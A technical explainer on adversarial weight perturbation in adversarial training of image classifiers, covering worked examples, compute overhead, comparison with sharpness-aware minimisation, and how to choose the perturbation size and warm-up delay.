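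| | w₁ | w₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient at the starting weights | 3 | 36 |
| Perturbation v | 0.0042 | 0.0498 |
| Gradient at the moved weights | 3.0042 | 36.4484 |
| Weights after the AWP step | 2.96996 | 3.6355 |
| Weights after a plain gradient step | 2.97000 | 3.6400 |

The perturbation raises the loss from 76.5 to about 78.3 and points almost entirely along w₂. Compared with the plain step, AWP shrinks w₂ by an extra 0.0045 and w₁ by an extra 0.00004, a ratio of 108 to 1. Curvature contributes a factor of 81 to this ratio because it has two effects. The gradient is nine times as large per unit of weight along w₂, which makes v larger in that direction, and the gradient also grows nine times as fast for each unit moved along w₂. The remaining factor of 4/3 comes from the larger starting value of w₂.

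Raising the learning rate by about 1.25% would also bring w₂ to 3.6355, but it would enlarge the step in w₁ by the same percentage, whereas AWP enlarges that step by only 0.14%.

Forgetting to subtract v would leave w₂ at 3.6853, higher than after the plain step. Every batch would then also shift the weights in a direction that increases the loss.

The layer-wise limit gives a different result if the two weights belong to separate layers. Each weight then moves by 1% of its own size, so v = (0.03, 0.04) and both gradients grow by 1%. The new weights are 2.9697 and 3.6364. The weight in the steep direction still shrinks by more, but nearly all of the perturbation is no longer in that direction. AWP therefore perturbs steep directions more within a layer, but it perturbs every layer with a nonzero gradient by the full amount allowed, even if the loss barely depends on that layer.

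Because the formula discards the gradient's length, v stays the same size even near a minimum. Suppose a single weight is at 4.001, the minimum is at 4, and the curvature is 9. A plain step moves the weight by 0.00009, but an AWP step moves it by 0.0037, far past the minimum. With a curvature of 1, the AWP step would be only 0.0004. AWP therefore keeps moving the weights much more near a sharp minimum than near a flat one. This may partly explain why the training loss stayed high in Xu and Zhang's runs with AWP.

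### How many steps are enough

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* tests the step counts on the running example's PreAct ResNet-18, with PGD-20 as the test attack. Ten PGD steps, one weight step and one alternation gave a best robust accuracy of 55.39%. Using five or ten weight steps gave almost the same result. Two or three alternations improved accuracy slightly but required much more computation.

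The default step size may partly explain why extra weight steps did so little. Ten steps of γ/10 reach the limit only if they all point the same way, so a search that changes direction ends with a smaller perturbation than a single full step. The PGD attack on the images doesn't have this problem, since its ten steps cover more than the full width of the allowed range. The comparison therefore does not rule out a gain from several larger weight steps with projection.

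Some later work uses more weight steps. In *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, the GitHub user yj373 sets ten steps in the example commands for plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART. The commands alone do not show whether the extra steps help that variant.

The number of PGD steps matters much more. When Addepalli and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 using TRADES with AWP, ten PGD steps gave 55.9% robust accuracy under GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack, while two steps gave 41.6% with almost the same natural accuracy. Perturbing the weights did not make up for a weak attack on the images. They reached 55.6% with two steps by gradually raising the input budget during training, lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve and averaging the weights over time.

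### What the weight step costs

Nearly all the computing time goes into forward passes, which compute the loss, and backward passes, which compute its gradient. In plain adversarial training with PGD-10, each batch needs ten forward-backward pairs for the attack and one for the update. AWP adds one pair to find v. The training gradient needs no extra pair because AWP computes it at w + v instead of w.

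The computation in other set-ups can be counted the same way. TRADES needs two pairs for each weight gradient because both the clean and the altered images go through the network.

| Set-up | Pairs without weight step | Pairs with weight step | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Adversarial training, 2 PGD steps | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| Adversarial training, 10 PGD steps | 11 | 12 | 9% |
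| TRADES, 2 PGD steps | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| TRADES, 10 PGD steps | 12 | 14 | 17% |

For ten PGD steps, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a training-time overhead of about 8%, close to the 9% in the table. The overhead is small because the attack on the images already takes so much time.

Timings by Addepalli and colleagues fit the count fairly well. On a ResNet-18, an epoch took 182 seconds with plain adversarial training and 228 seconds with TRADES and AWP together, an increase of 25%. The increase expected from the table is 27% (14 pairs against 11). They also added a weight step to two methods with two-step attacks, using a Wide ResNet. The time per epoch rose from 267 to 396 seconds (48%) for one and from 334 to 530 seconds (59%) for the other. AWP should therefore take a much larger share of the time when the attack is shortened to speed up adversarial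 training.

AWP's exact overhead also depends on the implementation. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and roughly half of that goes into gradients for the weights, which the PGD attack does not need. Skipping them during the attack reduces the attack's computation but not AWP's, so AWP's relative overhead with ten PGD steps rises from 9% to about 13%.

The added computation is no longer small with more weight steps or alternations. With ten weight steps, a training step takes 21 forward-backward pairs, nearly twice as many as in plain adversarial training. With three alternations, it takes 34, because each alternation repeats the whole PGD attack.

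### Parameters, copies and batch normalisation

The formulas leave some choices to the programmer, including which parameters to perturb. A network contains convolutional filters, weight matrices, biases, and the scale and shift values of its normalisation layers. A relative limit suits the filters and matrices, but it makes little sense for a bias or shift that starts at zero, because the limit would also be zero. The natural choice is to perturb only the filters and matrices. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero if a layer's gradient is zero.

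Where batch normalisation directly follows a convolution, the perturbation changes the direction of the filter weights while barely changing their length. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard mean and variance, so multiplying a filter by a constant has practically no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights. At γ = 0.01, the layer's weight vector rotates by about 0.6 degrees and its length grows by only 0.005%.

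The program can compute v on a proxy, a second copy of the network that receives the current weights at each batch. It finds the gradient on the proxy and applies the perturbation to the main network. For a ResNet-18, the copy takes about 45 megabytes in single precision, which is small compared with the memory needed for training. The proxy also keeps the two gradients separate. Libraries such as PyTorch add each new gradient to the stored one until the program clears it, so a program that used one network without clearing g would update with g + h. In the two-weight example, this would take w₂ to about 3.28 instead of 3.64, as if the learning rate had doubled.

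During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch and also updates running averages, which the network uses at test time. The training gradient is computed at the moved weights, w + v, but the finished network uses the unmoved weights, so running averages from the pass at w + v match a slightly different network. The program can instead collect them in the pass that finds g, which runs on the same altered images at w. If it uses a proxy, it then has to copy the averages back to the main network. Another option is to recompute them after training by passing training images through the finished network.

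How much this matters for AWP probably depends on γ. Addepalli and colleagues found that very small differences in running averages could noticeably affect performance, so this is worth checking. In one of their tests, using the same normalisation layers for simple and strong augmentations cut robust accuracy from 51.8% to 43.6%. But that mismatch came from different kinds of images, and a 1% change in the weights may have a much smaller effect.

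Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each update. If the optimiser runs before the program subtracts v, it applies the decay to w + v instead of w. This changes the decay term by at most a fraction γ, and the term is already small, so either order works.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM also dates from 2020 and uses almost the same weight step, but in ordinary training. It minimises the worst loss within a fixed distance r of the current weights:

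$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\| \le r} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_{w+v}(x_i), y_i)$$

An L2 penalty on the weights usually accompanies this term. The two methods compare as follows:

| | SAM | AWP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Unaltered | Altered by PGD |
| Limit on the weight change | One absolute limit for all weights together | A fraction γ of each layer's norm |
| Search for the worst weight change | One gradient step | One gradient step by default |
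| Training gradient | At the moved weights | At the moved weights |
| Extra cost | About 100% | About 8% with ten PGD steps |

In the one-layer example, SAM with r = 0.05 gives the same perturbation as AWP with γ = 0.01. If the two weights were in separate layers, SAM would still move them by (0.004, 0.050), but AWP would move them by (0.03, 0.04). SAM moves the layers with the largest gradients most. With an input budget of zero, AWP becomes a version of SAM that limits each layer's perturbation relative to the norm of that layer's weights.

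This similarity raises the question of whether the weight step gives any robustness without the attack on the images. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that it gives some. They used AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 32/255:

| Training method | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam (a standard optimiser) | 76.0 | 3.4 |
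| SAM | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM improved both accuracies over Adam, but its robust accuracy was less than half that of either form of adversarial training. The attack budget was also small, a quarter of the 128/255 that *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* uses for its L2 experiments. The result is not a reason to drop the input attack in a setting like the running example.

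To explain the gain, Zhang, He and colleagues consider a linear layer that turns an input x into Wx. Changing the input by d adds Wd to the output, and changing the weights by D adds Dx. If the later layers tolerate changes of the form Dx, they should also tolerate some of the form Wd. For any one image, a suitable D can reproduce any change Wd exactly. However, SAM uses one D for a whole batch, whereas an attacker can choose a different d for each image, so tolerating the shared D guarantees much less about tolerating the attacks.

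They also analyse a simple model with two labels, +1 and −1. One feature equals the label with probability p, and a small attack cannot flip its sign. Another n features each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of μ times the label. These are individually weak, and an attacker can easily shift them. The ratio R of the weight on the robust feature to the total weight on the others determines how robust a linear classifier is. The three training methods give:

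$$R_{\text{standard}} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n\mu}, \qquad R_{\text{adversarial}} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n(\mu-\epsilon)}, \qquad R_{\text{SAM}} \approx R_{\text{standard}}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}r^2\right)$$

The attack lowers the useful mean of each weak feature from μ to μ − ε, so adversarial training relies on those features less. SAM shifts weight in the same direction, but only in proportion to r². With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training doubles R, whereas SAM with r = 0.1 raises it by 0.7%. Doubling R with SAM would require r to be about 1.2, where the small-r approximation no longer holds. The model therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not explain a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% in a deep network.

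Zhang, He and colleagues recommend SAM as a substitute for adversarial training only when natural accuracy has priority. Three of them, Wei, Zhu and Zhang, had already proposed it as a lightweight substitute "under certain requirements" in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

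## Choosing the size of the weight perturbation

Most published work sets the perturbation size γ to 0.005 or 0.01, so each layer's weights move by 0.5% or 1% of their norm. For a layer with norm 10, γ = 0.005 allows a change of norm 0.05. Spread over the 2.4 million weights of one of the largest convolutions in a ResNet-18, that is about 0.00003 per weight, compared with a typical weight of about 0.0065. Changes this small matter only because AWP computes them together to raise the loss. Random noise has to be far larger to have a comparable effect.

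### Why the limit is relative to each layer

Suppose two successive layers of a ReLU network each have norm 10. Multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the output unchanged but changes the norms to 100 and 1. Before this rescaling, an absolute limit of 0.05 on the perturbation of each layer allowed a change of 0.5% in both. Afterwards, the same limit allows 0.05% in the first and 5% in the second.

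With a relative limit, the allowed lengths become 0.5 and 0.005, and the perturbed network computes the same function as it would without the rescaling. The direction of the perturbation doesn't change either, because rescaling a layer changes only the length of its gradient, which AWP discards. A given γ therefore has the same effect however the network's scale is divided between its layers.

The scale of the weights also changes during training. Weight decay can shrink the weights of a layer followed by batch normalisation without changing the output, so a fixed absolute limit would allow a stronger perturbation as the weight norm fell. The choice of norm seems to matter much less. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* found almost no difference in robust test accuracy between L1 and L2.

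Published formulas do not always show the layer-wise limit. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives a single limit for all the weights, ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖w‖. Code that followed this formula literally could put the whole perturbation into one layer. In a network of 18 layers with equal norms, that layer could change by 4.2γ times its own norm, so a γ tuned under one rule does not transfer to the other.

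A relative limit corrects for scale, but layers can also differ in how much a 1% change in their weights raises the loss. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) estimates the average curvature per weight in each layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and finds that it varies more than tenfold between layers. It concludes that a single perturbation strength suits such a network badly. The measurement only partly supports that conclusion for AWP, because curvature depends on the scale of the weights. If a layer's weights grow tenfold with the output unchanged, its curvature falls a hundredfold, while the squared length of AWP's perturbation rises a hundredfold. The relevant quantity is therefore curvature multiplied by the layer's squared norm, which could vary more or less than curvature alone.

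Other methods divide the perturbation differently. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* shows that Adaptive SAM is equivalent to multiplying each weight by an adversarially chosen factor. A weight near zero therefore barely moves, even in a layer with a large norm. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) varies the perturbation by layer to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a failure specific to adversarial training with weak, fast attacks.

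### What the sweeps found

Two groups trained the running example's PreAct ResNet-18 with a range of perturbation sizes γ and measured robust accuracy on test images with PGD-20. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, both plain adversarial training and TRADES improved notably for γ between 0.001 and 0.005. The best value differed between the two methods, but their useful ranges overlapped. The second group tested only plain adversarial training and found that the useful range extended up to 0.01. At 0.02, the weight loss landscape was flattest and the robust generalisation gap smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

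The best γ for plain adversarial training is somewhat unclear because the paper reports the same best robust accuracy, 55.39%, for γ = 0.01 in one experiment and γ = 0.005 in another. The final robust accuracy, the natural accuracies and all the standard deviations also match exactly, so both entries almost certainly describe the same five runs, and one of the stated γ values is probably wrong. Yu and colleagues used 0.01 for their method with cross-entropy, citing earlier work, and kept published settings for AWP, which reached 55.54%. This is consistent with 0.01 being the best value, but 0.005 might work equally well.

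Yu and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, from one eighth of the default to eight times the default, as well as zero. If the default was their 0.01, the non-zero sizes ran from 0.00125 to 0.08. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it markedly. They explain the decline by arguing that a network that has to withstand large weight changes has less capacity left to withstand altered images.

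They also attribute most of AWP's benefit to preventing robust overfitting. The running example supports this, since AWP raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points at the best checkpoint but by 10.3 points, to 54.73%, at the last. A perturbation size that stops the late decline may therefore differ from the one that gives the highest peak, so a sweep should record robust accuracy at both checkpoints.

### Balancing training accuracy against the gap

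Increasing the perturbation size γ lowers robust training accuracy and narrows the gap between robust training and test accuracy. Robust test accuracy therefore rises only while the gap shrinks faster than training accuracy falls.

| Perturbation size | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too small (below about 0.001) | Keeps rising, to about 84% | Peaks after the first learning-rate cut, then falls to about 43% | Large, about 41 points by the end |
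| Suitable (about 0.001 to 0.01) | Ends lower | Higher peak and a smaller later fall | Smaller |
| Too large (0.02 and above) | Low, because the network is hard to train | Lower, even at its peak | Smallest |

The ranges apply to the running example, and the first row is for training without AWP. Tuning γ to minimise the gap, or to make the landscape as flat as possible, would lead to a value in the bottom row.

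The steep decline at large sizes is less surprising given how the perturbation's effect grows. For a fixed direction of the perturbation, the rise in loss is roughly

$$\rho(w+v) - \rho(w) \approx a\gamma + \tfrac{1}{2}b\gamma^2$$

where a depends on the gradient and b on the curvature. Going from 0.005 to 0.02 multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 16. Late in training, when the gradient is small and the curvature is high, the second term can dominate. Even 0.01 may be slightly too strong by then, since Xu and Zhang's measurements at that size suggested that AWP penalised curvature the network needed.

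Yu and colleagues deal with the side effects of a strong perturbation without reducing γ. Their method, Robust Weight Perturbation, computes the weight perturbation only from images with low adversarial loss. In their experiments, this was enough to stop robust overfitting, whereas computing the perturbation from high-loss images failed to stop it and reduced robustness.

### Values in later work

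Later papers mostly keep the two original values. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) choose between them according to the loss. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) use the smaller value with cross-entropy too.

| Work | Loss and network | γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
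| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | Cross-entropy, PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.01 (0.005 in one comparison) |
| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | Cross-entropy, TRADES, MART and RST, Wide ResNets | 0.005 |
| Yu and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 0.01 |
| Yu and colleagues | TRADES and RST | 0.005 |
| Kanai and colleagues | Cross-entropy, Wide ResNet | 0.01 |
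| Kanai and colleagues | TRADES, Wide ResNet | 0.005 |
| Wu and colleagues | Cross-entropy, ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet | 0.005 |
| yj373 | Geometry-aware variant, cross-entropy, PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.0125 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these groups took the value from earlier papers and did not report a new sweep.

The 0.0125 comes from a method that also changes the loss. It builds on GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training), which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. In the form that Kanai and colleagues describe, an image's weight before normalisation is

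$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\left(1 - \tfrac{2k}{K}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here k is the smallest number of PGD steps that makes the network misclassify the image, K is the number of steps in the full attack, and λ is a hyperparameter. With K = 10 and λ = 3, the value Kanai and colleagues used from epoch 50, the weight is about 1 for an image that the network misclassifies before the attack begins and 0.018 for one that needs all ten steps.

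GAIRAT scores well under PGD but poorly under AutoAttack, where Kanai and colleagues measured 37.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 48.0% for plain adversarial training. They found that GAIRAT leaves little margin between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up, even on easy images. Yixuan Jiang and Hsiao-Dong Chiang, who published the geometry-aware variant of weight perturbation in 2024, told peer reviewers that they added weight perturbation to GAIRAT because it converges to a sharp minimum.

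They chose the settings specific to their method from an ablation study. For L-infinity attacks, the example commands from yj373 use 0.0125 with cross-entropy. For L2 attacks, the commands use 0.005 with TRADES and 0.01 with MART. The 0.0125 setting does not justify raising γ in the running example, because the image weights and the ten-step search both differ from ordinary AWP.

### How loss, capacity and data affect the right size

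A smaller γ may suit TRADES because TRADES overfits less than cross-entropy training, though the evidence is indirect. In Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 5.6 points between the best and last checkpoints with cross-entropy and by 1.9 points with TRADES. The scale of the TRADES loss does not justify a smaller γ, since multiplying a loss by a constant leaves AWP's perturbation unchanged.

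Results on Wide ResNets suggest the same. With γ = 0.005, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a gain in AutoAttack accuracy of 3.1 points for TRADES but only 1.4 for cross-entropy. With γ = 0.01, Kanai and colleagues' cross-entropy network gained 3.1 points, reaching 55.0%. But they also changed the image preprocessing and started the perturbation later, so γ may not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues also reached 55.0% with γ = 0.005 by averaging the weights over training.

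If Yu and colleagues are right about capacity, a larger network should tolerate a given γ better. None of these studies swept γ across network sizes, but Wu and colleagues added AWP at γ = 0.005 to two networks on three datasets, including TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. All the runs used weight averaging, and half also used softened labels derived from the averaged network.

| Dataset | Labels | AutoAttack change, ResNet-18 (points) | AutoAttack change, Wide ResNet (points) |
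| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | +0.79 | +1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softened | +0.33 | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | +1.09 | +0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softened | +0.99 | +1.14 |
| TinyImageNet | Ordinary | +0.28 | +0.45 |
| TinyImageNet | Softened | −0.11 | +0.32 |

The larger network gained more in five of the six comparisons. The only decline was for the smaller network on the dataset with the most classes, where capacity is presumably tightest. Both results fit the capacity explanation, but most of the differences are under half a point, so run-to-run variation could account for much of the pattern.

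More training data should reduce the need for weight perturbation, because there is less overfitting to prevent. AWP at γ = 0.005 raised the AutoAttack accuracy of RST, which uses 500,000 extra images, by only 0.5 points. RST's natural accuracy fell by 1.4 points and its accuracy under a one-step attack by 1.7. Yu and colleagues also found mixed results, with AWP raising RST's accuracy under PGD-20 by 1.3 points but lowering it by 0.6 under C&W, an attack that targets the margin between class scores. One would expect such results from a perturbation that is slightly too large, so a smaller γ is worth trying with that much extra data. Pre-training on other images is different because the network still fine-tunes on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which it can overfit. AWP improved accuracy by 2.5 points in that case.

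Datasets of similar size can also need different values. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, γ = 0.01 improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN under both L-infinity and L2 budgets. The last checkpoint's robust accuracy was within a point of the best checkpoint's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on SVHN it was 3.3 points lower under the L-infinity budget and 4.8 points lower under the L2 budget. This late decline suggests that SVHN could benefit from a larger γ, although the paper does not test this.

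### A tuning procedure

Both published sweeps measured robustness on test images. The procedure below uses held-out training images instead, so that the test set does not influence the choice of perturbation size.

1. Set aside part of the training set before the first run. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 images to choose a checkpoint, but comparing sizes needs more. If two networks disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about 1 point with 1,000 images and 0.45 with 5,000.

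2. Train once with γ = 0 on the remaining images. This shows how far robust accuracy falls after its peak, and so how much there is to gain.

3. Start at 0.01 with cross-entropy or 0.005 with TRADES, then try half and double that value. If the best result is at either end, go one factor of two further. Finer steps are rarely worthwhile, since repeated runs at one size already vary by a few tenths of a point.

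4. Keep everything else fixed, including the number of weight steps, the choice of layers to perturb and the epoch at which perturbation starts. Log ‖v‖/‖w‖ for each layer. With one default step, it should equal γ in every perturbed layer with a nonzero gradient.

5. Run the whole learning-rate schedule. In the running example, overfitting sets in only after epoch 100, so stopping there would favour a γ that is too small. A shorter schedule can work if it keeps a long enough phase at the lower learning rates.

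6. After each epoch, measure PGD accuracy on the held-out images and on a fixed sample of training images. If held-out accuracy peaks and then falls while training accuracy climbs, increase γ. If both are low and close together, reduce it.

7. Choose the size with the highest held-out robust accuracy at its best checkpoint. If two sizes are within the margin of error, prefer the one with higher natural accuracy, which AWP can reduce: in the running example it fell from 85.6% to 82.0% at the best checkpoint.

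8. Run AutoAttack on the held-out images for the two leading sizes, with more than one random seed if the budget allows. Use the test set only once, for the final model.

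## Choosing when weight perturbation starts

A training program can apply the chosen γ from the first batch or keep γ at zero for a warm-up period. Its length is a single number in the training script, and published set-ups use 0, 5 or 10 epochs. There is little evidence for any of these values, and in the running example the choice probably matters much less than γ does.

### Other settings called warm-up

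"Warm-up" has two other common meanings in adversarial training. A learning-rate warm-up raises the learning rate gradually to its full value over the first epochs. An input-budget warm-up does the same with ε, so that the network meets weak attacks before strong ones. The AWP warm-up is normally a switch, with no gradual rise. With a ten-epoch warm-up and the running example's values, the three settings would work like this:

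| Setting | First epoch | After ten epochs | Effect in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning-rate warm-up | Learning rate near 0 | 0.1 | Smaller weight updates |
| Input-budget warm-up | ε near 0 | 8/255 | Weaker attacks on the images |
| AWP warm-up | γ = 0 | γ = 0.01 | Plain adversarial training at full strength |

The settings are independent, so a script can contain all three, and a paper that mentions "warm-up" without further detail could mean any of them. In code, the AWP version is one condition around the weight step:

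```
if epoch >= awp_warmup:      # epochs counted from 0
    compute v as usual
else:
    v = 0
```

With a warm-up setting of 10, the program trains epochs 0 to 9 without weight perturbation. If it resumes from a checkpoint without restoring the epoch counter, it will run the warm-up again.

### Delays in published set-ups

The procedure in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* perturbs the weights for every batch, with no delay. The delay appears only in code. According to Kanai and colleagues, the original program for TRADES with AWP starts the perturbation after 10 epochs, and they used the same delay for all their AWP runs. The example commands from yj373 use different values, as do those for *A2 efficient automated attacker for boosting adversarial training*, a method that automates the choice of training attack and builds on the AWP code.

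| Work | Loss | Network | Delay (epochs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kanai and colleagues | Cross-entropy, TRADES | Wide ResNet | 10 |
| yj373 | Cross-entropy | PreAct ResNet-18 | 5 |
| yj373 | MART | PreAct ResNet-18 | 5 |
| yj373 | TRADES | PreAct ResNet-18 | 0 |
| *A2 efficient automated attacker for boosting adversarial training* | The script's default | Wide ResNet | 0 |

These values do not vary consistently with the loss. TRADES has the longest delay in one set-up and none in another, although the second uses an L2 budget. The values look more like inherited defaults than the result of tuning.

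The A2 commands for runs without AWP set the delay to 200, so in a 200-epoch run the perturbation never starts. Anyone who copies one of these commands and adds a value for γ without changing the delay will run plain adversarial training and may mistakenly report it as AWP.

### Whether an early start hinders learning

One argument for a delay is that early perturbation could prevent the network from learning. A peer reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* worried that constantly perturbing the weights in the worst direction might make learning difficult. The researchers replied that γ confines the perturbation to a small region and pointed to a training curve that converged.

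A strong attack on the images can block early learning, which is one motivation for an input-budget warm-up. A linear classifier shows how. Suppose the labels y are +1 and −1, the loss is logistic, and m is the average of yx over the training images. An L-infinity attacker can lower every image's margin by ε‖w‖₁. Near w = 0 the average loss is then

$$\rho(w) \approx \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^\top w - \epsilon\|w\|_1\right)$$

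If ε is at least as large as every component of m in absolute value, the bracket cannot be positive, so no small change to the weights lowers the loss. The loss is convex, so w = 0 minimizes it, and the classifier gives every image the same score.

A weight perturbation with a relative limit behaves differently. With clean images and a perturbation of length at most γ‖w‖, the loss near zero is

$$\max_{\|v\| \le \gamma\|w\|} L(w+v) \approx \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^\top w - \gamma\|m\|\,\|w\|\right)$$

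Moving the weights in the direction of m now lowers the loss at 1 − γ times the normal rate. With γ = 0.01, learning starts 1% more slowly, and only a γ of 1 or more would stop it. Input perturbation behaves differently because its budget stays at 8/255 however small the weights are, while the weight perturbation shrinks with them. A deep network can react more strongly than this model, because v concentrates on the directions in each layer that affect the loss most. The example still shows that experience with large input budgets does not apply to AWP.

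The perturbation can also be compared with the weight updates. Suppose a layer has norm 10 and a gradient of length 0.5. With γ = 0.01, v has length 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, a plain gradient step without momentum has length 0.05, so the perturbation is as long as 2 steps. If the gradient keeps the same length, the perturbation is as long as 20 steps after the first learning rate cut and 200 after the second. In the running example, AWP is therefore weakest relative to the weight updates in the first hundred epochs. If the reviewer's concern applies at all, it applies late in training, when the gradient is small and v keeps its full length, so delaying the start of AWP does not address it.

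A learning-rate warm-up reverses this order at the start. In the example, if the learning rate begins at 0.001, the perturbation is again as long as 200 steps. A script that combines the two should therefore probably keep AWP off until the learning rate reaches its full value.

Another concern is that a small change to small weights could completely change the worst-case image, so that the images computed before the weight step would be out of date after it. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, studied this dependence. For a linear classifier and an L2 budget, they proved that

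$$\|x'(w_1) - x'(w_2)\| \le \frac{\epsilon}{w_{\min}}\,\|w_1 - w_2\|$$

where x'(w) is the worst-case image for weights w, and w_min is a lower bound on the norm of the weights. The bound becomes looser as the weights shrink, which might seem to favour waiting until they have grown. But AWP's limit shrinks along with them. Setting ‖w₁ − w₂‖ to γ‖w‖ and w_min to (1 − γ)‖w‖ gives a change of at most εγ/(1 − γ), which is about 1% of the input budget at any scale.

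With an L-infinity budget, the worst-case image can change abruptly because the sign of each weight determines which way the attacker shifts the matching pixel. When a weight changes sign, that pixel moves by 2ε. If the weights and the perturbation were independent and normally distributed, γ = 0.01 would flip about 0.3% of the signs. This share depends only on γ, so it would not differ in the early epochs either.

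A weaker version of the argument, that a delay would save some computing time without making the final network any better, is more convincing. Early in training, the network has hardly formed any features, and its weights will move a long way before they settle. Flatness around the first epoch's weights therefore has no obvious value for the final weights, so perturbing them that early would be wasted effort.

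Other methods that use information from a partly trained network also have a warm-up period. GAIRAT weights each image by how many attack steps it takes to fool the network. Kanai and colleagues set its λ to infinity until epoch 50, which gives every image the same weight. The step counts probably mean little before then. But a poor image weight distorts the training loss directly, whereas a poor choice of v only changes the network weights at which AWP computes the gradient of the full loss.

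The experiments also suggest that AWP can start immediately. Xu and Zhang applied it from the first epoch and still saw its benefits late in training, but the training loss in that run was high, so an early start may contribute to underfitting.

### Waiting until overfitting begins

The argument for a longer delay is that AWP is meant to prevent robust overfitting, which starts only after epoch 100 in the running example. The weight loss landscape also stays flat until then, so AWP probably has little to correct before that point. Delays of 0, 10 and 50 epochs should therefore give similar results.

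Starting as late as epoch 100 is riskier. AWP raises robust accuracy by 2.6 points even at the best checkpoint, and the published figures do not show where this gain comes from. It may come entirely from the later epochs, which AWP turns from harmful into useful, or it may depend on the weights the network reaches under perturbation before the first learning-rate cut. A run that starts AWP at epoch 100 and matches the full gain would rule out the second explanation.

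The right limit also depends on the dataset and the learning-rate schedule. On SVHN, overfitting starts around epoch 10, so a ten-epoch delay copied from CIFAR-10 would leave AWP off for almost all of the useful period. With a cosine or cyclic schedule on CIFAR-10, the gap widens later than in the running example. In a 30-epoch run, a ten-epoch delay would take a third of training. Setting the delay relative to the peak of an unperturbed run is therefore safer than copying a number of epochs.

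### What a delay saves

A delay also saves a little computing time. If AWP adds 8% to the time per epoch, leaving it off for the first 10 of 200 epochs saves about 0.4% of the total. Longer delays save more, especially when the attack on the images is short or the weight search takes many steps. The table lists the number of forward-backward pairs over 200 epochs and the saving compared with perturbing the weights throughout.

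| Set-up | Start at epoch 10 | Start at epoch 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, 10 PGD steps, 1 weight step | 0.4% | 4% |
| TRADES, 10 PGD steps, 1 weight step | 0.7% | 7% |
| TRADES, 2 PGD steps, 1 weight step | 1.7% | 17% |
| Adversarial training, 10 PGD steps, 10 weight steps | 2.4% | 24% |
| SAM in ordinary training | 2.5% | 25% |

In the running example, saving compute is a weak reason to choose a ten-epoch warm-up and a modest reason to choose a hundred-epoch one. It matters more with a two-step attack, or with the ten weight steps in the commands from yj373.

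### A comparison with several changes at once

The only reported result in favour of a delay comes from Kanai and colleagues. They trained Wide ResNets with cross-entropy and AWP, using either the original AWP set-up for cross-entropy or the set-up for TRADES with its loss replaced by cross-entropy. They adopted the second because it gave better robust accuracy. They note that this set-up starts AWP after 10 epochs and does not standardise the images.

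Standardising subtracts the average colour from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. This centres the network's inputs on zero and makes them about four times as large. It also changes what the zeros padding the image's border represent, from black to the average colour. Kanai and colleagues switched to a different program, which also introduced any other differences between the two scripts. They do not report a run that changes only the delay.

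Their published figures give a rough idea of the combined effect of these choices. Under AutoAttack, a Wide ResNet with AWP reached 53.2% in their 2021 paper and 55.0% in their 2022 paper, while plain adversarial training reached 51.9% in both. In a separate study, Yu and colleagues kept the original AWP settings and measured 53.6%.

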